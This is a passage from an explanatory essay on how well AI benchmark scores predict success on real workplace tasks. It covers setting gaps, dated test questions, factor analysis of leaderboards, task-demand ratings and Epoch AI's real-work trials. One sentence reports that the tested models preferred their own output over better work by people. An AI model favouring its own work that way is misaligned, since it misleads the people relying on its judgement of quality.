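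The two parts can also offset each other. If the forecast had been 50, it would have been 18 points too low for the benchmark and only 5 points too high for the firm. Someone who saw only the firm's result would think the forecast was good. If the forecaster then improved the method and got the benchmark exactly right, the error for the firm would grow from 5 points to 23.

The subtraction works only if both settings use the same unit. Otherwise, a forecaster needs another way to link them, such as a curve fitted to results from models tested in both. For rates of misbehaviour, the same split works with ratios. OpenAI used this method to separate the effect of changed conversations from the effect of the mismatch between its simulation and the real product.

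### Measuring the setting gap

The firm can estimate the gap by trying a current model on its own work. Suppose the year-four model, which scored 55 on the benchmark, succeeds on 35 percent of the firm's tasks. The gap is 20 points, and subtracting it from 66 gives a corrected forecast of 46 for the firm in year five. The true figure is 45, and the error of 1 point again has two parts:

(F − B) + (gap in year five − gap in year four) = −2 + 3 = 1

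After the correction, the forecast requires only that the gap between the two settings stay about the same, not that the settings be alike. This is a much weaker assumption, but it can still be wrong.

A small trial can detect a large gap but can't track how it changes. With 40 tasks and a success rate of 35 percent, chance gives a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the firm could be fairly sure the gap is above zero but not whether it is 10 or 30 points. To detect a change of 3 points between two years, it would need about 2,100 separate tasks in each year, or fewer if it gave both models the same tasks.

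A trial at one firm is also weak evidence about the next firm. Suppose five firms have gaps of 5, 10, 18, 23 and 30 points. If a forecaster predicts each firm's gap from the average of the other four, the root-mean-square error is 11 points, compared with 19 for assuming no gap. Testing thousands more tasks at the same five firms would hardly reduce this error, because it comes from differences between firms.

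This test works only if the forecaster holds out whole firms. If they instead set aside a random fifth of the tasks from all five firms, every firm would appear in both the fit and the test. The forecaster could then use each firm's own gap, and the error would look much smaller than the error to expect at a sixth firm. Likewise, if the forecast will be used on new products, occupations or kinds of task, the ones in the test must be entirely absent from the fit.

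### Ageing test questions

Some of the setting gap arises because people ask models about this year's software, laws and research, while benchmark questions may have been collected years ago. Thomas and colleagues measured this effect in October 2026 with 19 open models and 12 sets of dated questions. Six of the 19 are other models on the list with extended reasoning switched on. The tasks included classifying patents, matching legal citations, finding the root cause of software vulnerabilities and answering biomedical questions.

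They grouped the questions by year and predicted each model's accuracy on the next year's questions. Since the models never changed, any change in accuracy beyond sampling noise had to come from the questions. Predicting the mean of all earlier years gave an average error of 3.1 percentage points, while persistence, which predicts the same accuracy as the year before, gave 2.0. A straight line fitted to the earlier years had an error of 2.8 points, and Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model, had an error of 1.9.

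Old questions can also lead a developer to pick the wrong model. In a test of sorting scientific papers by title, the model with the best average over all earlier years was Llama 3.1 70B for each of 11 test years, but Qwen3 32B with extended reasoning did best in ten of those test years. Llama's average stayed higher because it had been ahead on older papers.

Better forecasts of the score do not always help in choosing the best model. With monthly data, forecasting from the latest score instead of the historical mean cut the average error by 20 percent, but led to the best model being chosen less often. Most of the improvement came from reducing errors that all the models shared. If a month's questions are unusually hard, for example, every model scores lower and the ranking stays the same. After the researchers removed the shared part, the reduction in error was only 3 percent.

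These results are a good reason to put dates on test questions and give recent ones more weight. They provide much less evidence about new uses, because each forecast for patents used earlier results on patents, and each forecast for legal citations used earlier results on legal citations. The data include 19 models' scores on 12 tasks, so someone could run a harder and more relevant test by predicting the scores on one task from those on the other 11.

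The models come from 2024 and 2025, but the questions go back as far as 1999. A forecast from 2012 to 2013 therefore uses a recent model's score on one batch of old questions to predict its score on another, and the model may have seen some of those questions in training. On LiveCodeBench, the researchers repeated the test using only problems that appeared after each model's training cutoff. Forecasts based on the latest score still had an average error 39 percent lower than those based on the historical mean, so memorisation does not explain the advantage on that benchmark.

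### Predicting one benchmark from the others

A forecaster who has no results from real work can at least check whether some benchmarks predict others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did this with a public leaderboard saved on 6 July 2026. Four of its benchmarks imitate paid work. GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 covers command-line work, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking require a model to use tools while dealing with a simulated customer. Another eight cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions. Zhu had complete scores for 96 model configurations, counting the same model with two reasoning settings as two configurations.

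Zhu first looked for a separate ability behind the four work benchmarks. He used factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many scores with a few hidden quantities called factors. A standard rule keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. With each benchmark's variation counted as one unit, the leading factor explained 9.53 of the 12 units, far above the 1.79 that random data could plausibly produce. The next factor explained 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Only one factor passed, even after Zhu removed the part of every score that rose with release date. The four work benchmarks therefore don't measure a distinct ability by this structural test.

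The predictive test used a leave-one-benchmark-out design:

1. Choose one work benchmark as the target and remove its scores from the predictors.
2. Divide the 96 configurations into five groups and set one group aside.
3. Use the other four groups to learn how the target relates to the remaining 11 benchmarks, summarised either as a plain average or as three factors.
4. Predict the target scores of the group set aside, and repeat until every group has had its turn.
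5. Repeat for the other three work benchmarks.

Zhu recalculated the factors in every round so that the held-out configurations could not influence them. The plain average explained 77 percent of the variation in the held-out scores, and the three factors explained 81 percent. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it stayed the same when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. By this test, a single number leaves out information that helps predict scores on work benchmarks.

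The two tests give different results mainly because their thresholds are very different. A group of benchmarks counts as a factor only if it shares enough variation to stand out from random data, which is difficult with 96 configurations and benchmarks that are all highly correlated. Much less shared variation can measurably improve a prediction. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the four work benchmarks, so the extra information is not specific to work and the two results are compatible.

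Zhu fixed the hypotheses 59 minutes before saving the leaderboard, but the scores were already public, so the study is outcome-blinded at best. The predictive result also depends on the method used for step 3, which the plan did not name. Zhu reports the result for ridge regression, a linear method that fitted the data best. Zhu also discloses that with two methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the plain average on all four work benchmarks, and by a wider margin than their lead under ridge regression. The advantage of three factors over one average is therefore fragile, and the 77 percent from the plain average is more important for transfer.

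That figure also has to be compared with a baseline, because newer models are better at almost everything, and two benchmarks can be highly correlated simply because scores on both rise over time. Release timing and model scale alone explained 46 percent of the variation. The plain average removed about 58 percent of the remaining squared error, which is still a substantial improvement.

The test was easier in several ways than forecasting for a new setting. When Zhu held out GDPval, the other three work benchmarks were still among the predictors. The groups mixed old and new models, so later results could help predict earlier ones. Most importantly, step 3 uses about 77 configurations' real scores on the target benchmark, and a firm that has never tried a model has no such scores.

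Even with these advantages, individual predictions could be far off. The predictions for GDPval were the best of the four, but one version of Grok 4.3 scored more than one standard deviation above its prediction. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was among the models that scored well below theirs. Their other scores would have misled a developer choosing between these models.

### Predicting success from the demands of a task

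A setting gap may arise simply because the new setting has a different mix of tasks. Suppose the invented model succeeds on 80 percent of routine tasks and 30 percent of hard ones in both settings. If 76 percent of the benchmark's tasks are routine, the model scores 68 percent. If only 30 percent of the firm's tasks are routine, it succeeds on 45 percent of them overall. The firm could have predicted the whole 23-point gap by counting its hard tasks, without running the model.

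Doing this with real tasks requires a way to rate difficulty that works across benchmarks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for this. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long a task is. Each runs from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and the researchers checked a sample of the ratings against human judgments.

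Comparing a question's ratings with a model's abilities shows why the model might fail. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. For the actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models. Each statistical model estimated the language model's probability of success on a question from the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

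They scored these predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model answered correctly had received a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. An AUROC of 0.84 does not mean that 84 percent of the predictions were right. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual success rates. The averages in the table give more weight to the more accurate language models.

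| Held-out questions | AUROC, rated demands | AUROC, fine-tuned Llama | AUROC, word embeddings | Calibration error, rated demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.1 points |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 2.2 points |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 3.7 points |

The two rival methods predicted success from the wording of the question. One was a Llama model trained for the purpose, and the other used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. On new questions from familiar tasks, the Llama model did as well as the rated demands, so a forecaster who tested only on such questions would have had little reason to prefer the rated demands. A clear difference appeared only when the researchers held out whole benchmarks, and the embeddings then did slightly worse than guessing.

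The decline was larger for the models that matter most now. The AUROC of the rated demands fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on held-out benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for the reasoning model o1, the strongest in the study. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 still correctly answered a good share of those rated most demanding. They add that the 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands, and they expect a more varied set to improve predictions.

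The average calibration error of 3.7 points is encouraging for predicting success rates and not only rankings, but predictions for a particular benchmark could be much worse. The study covers models only up to early 2025 and uses mostly text questions with a definite answer. Hardly any of the questions required a model to work with people or act over many steps.

Rating tasks by their demands can correct for a different mix of tasks only if the ratings capture what makes the tasks hard. Two requests to fix a bug may look equally difficult, but one may depend on a decision that a firm's engineers never wrote down. If the model fails because it lacks that information, counting the tasks rated hard will not predict the failure, and the forecaster has to discover it by trying the model at the firm.

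### Benchmark scores beside real work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would, and Epoch AI judged the results by the standards it applies to human work. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

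A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported results for six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index. None met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on the index. The models often reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

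A model can average 82 percent and still fail every task, because a piece of work usually has to be right in every important part. A firm that wants to hand over the whole job will therefore care more about the share of tasks done to standard than about the average, which matters more to firms that can easily correct the remaining faults.

The 17-point difference is a problem for the corrected forecast, which subtracts the same gap from every model's benchmark result and so assumes that all models have the same gap in a given setting. Two models with about the same index score did very differently in the same setting, so any single correction would be wrong by at least 8 points for at least one of them. Firms may therefore have to estimate the gap separately for different developers' models, which requires more trials.

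Good forecasts of the index would not have shown whether a model could replace an employee at Epoch AI. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. Even so, anyone who took the record score to mean that the model could replace an employee there was too optimistic.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons for such gaps. Benchmark designers often choose questions to distinguish new models from older ones, not to compare them with people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to mark. Finally, developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark. This causes the most trouble for a forecaster, because it can raise the benchmark score without changing the success rate at the firm. The gap then grows, so a correction measured last year is too small.

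Some evidence suggests that the gap between benchmark estimates and performance inside companies is growing in software and research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that models inside OpenAI and Google handle tasks only a small fraction as long as benchmarks suggest. It also reports that the task length at 80 percent success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend predicts. If this is right, a firm that measured its gap in June and subtracted it from an accurate benchmark forecast would have overestimated the length of task that models could handle in October.

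Four months at one company is a short record, however, and part of the slowdown may arise because people tend to give better models harder and vaguer work. For example, a new model might succeed on 90 percent of routine tasks, up from 80, and 50 percent of hard tasks, up from 30. If staff also raise the share of hard tasks from 30 to 70 percent, the overall success rate falls from 65 to 62 percent, even though the new model is better at both kinds of task. A firm can avoid this problem by testing every new model on the same set of tasks.

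Most occupations have no benchmark to compare with real work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to the official list of American occupations and finds that only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five benchmark questions. Coverage is high in computing and mathematics (29 of 36 occupations) but low among healthcare practitioners (12 of 89) and in education and libraries (9 of 62). Mercor recruits experts to help develop and test AI models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that more benchmarks are needed. Its count also leaves out benchmarks that models have already mastered. Even so, forecasts of what AI will do in a hospital will probably have to rely on benchmarks from other fields, and the gap between those benchmarks and hospital work could be very large.

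### Whether general ability makes transfer predictable

There is strong evidence that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. Every pair of benchmarks in Zhu's data is positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and a plain average of a model's other scores predicts its score on a held-out benchmark fairly well. Firms also see this when a new generation of models is better at nearly everything they do. One could therefore argue that differences between settings matter less than this section suggests, because a forecaster who can predict general ability can predict results almost anywhere.

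But a high correlation does not fix the level. Suppose the success rate at the firm is always 23 points below the benchmark score. The correlation across models is then a perfect 1, and a firm that uses the benchmark score as its forecast is still off by 23 points every time. A correlation of 1 also leaves the rate of progress open. Both of these rules give 45 percent at the firm when the benchmark score is 68:

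W = B − 23
W = 0.5·B + 11

When the benchmark score reaches 90, the first rule gives a success rate of 67 percent at the firm and the second gives 56 percent. A trial with one model cannot distinguish between the two rules. Because older models usually remain available, a firm can try several models of different strength on the same tasks on the same day and see how quickly its own success rate rises with the benchmark score. Coaching or a new training method could still change the relationship for later models.

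General ability is also less helpful for choosing between models with similar scores. When Zhu compares models from very different dates, most of the differences between them are large and consistent across benchmarks. A buyer usually chooses among the best current models, whose general scores are close together, so the strengths that a general score leaves out matter more. For example, Epoch AI's two leading models would have seemed almost interchangeable for its work if judged by index score alone.

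The reply is most convincing for forecasts that a much stronger model will also do better on a new test of a familiar kind. There is some evidence that it also holds for forecasts of the actual success rate on such a test, provided that someone has rated the demands of the questions, as Zhou and colleagues did. None of these studies predicted a model's success rate at a workplace where no model had been tried. Until one does, a firm will learn more about the gap between benchmark results and results in its own workplace by testing a model on 40 of its own tasks than from another year of accurate benchmark forecasts.
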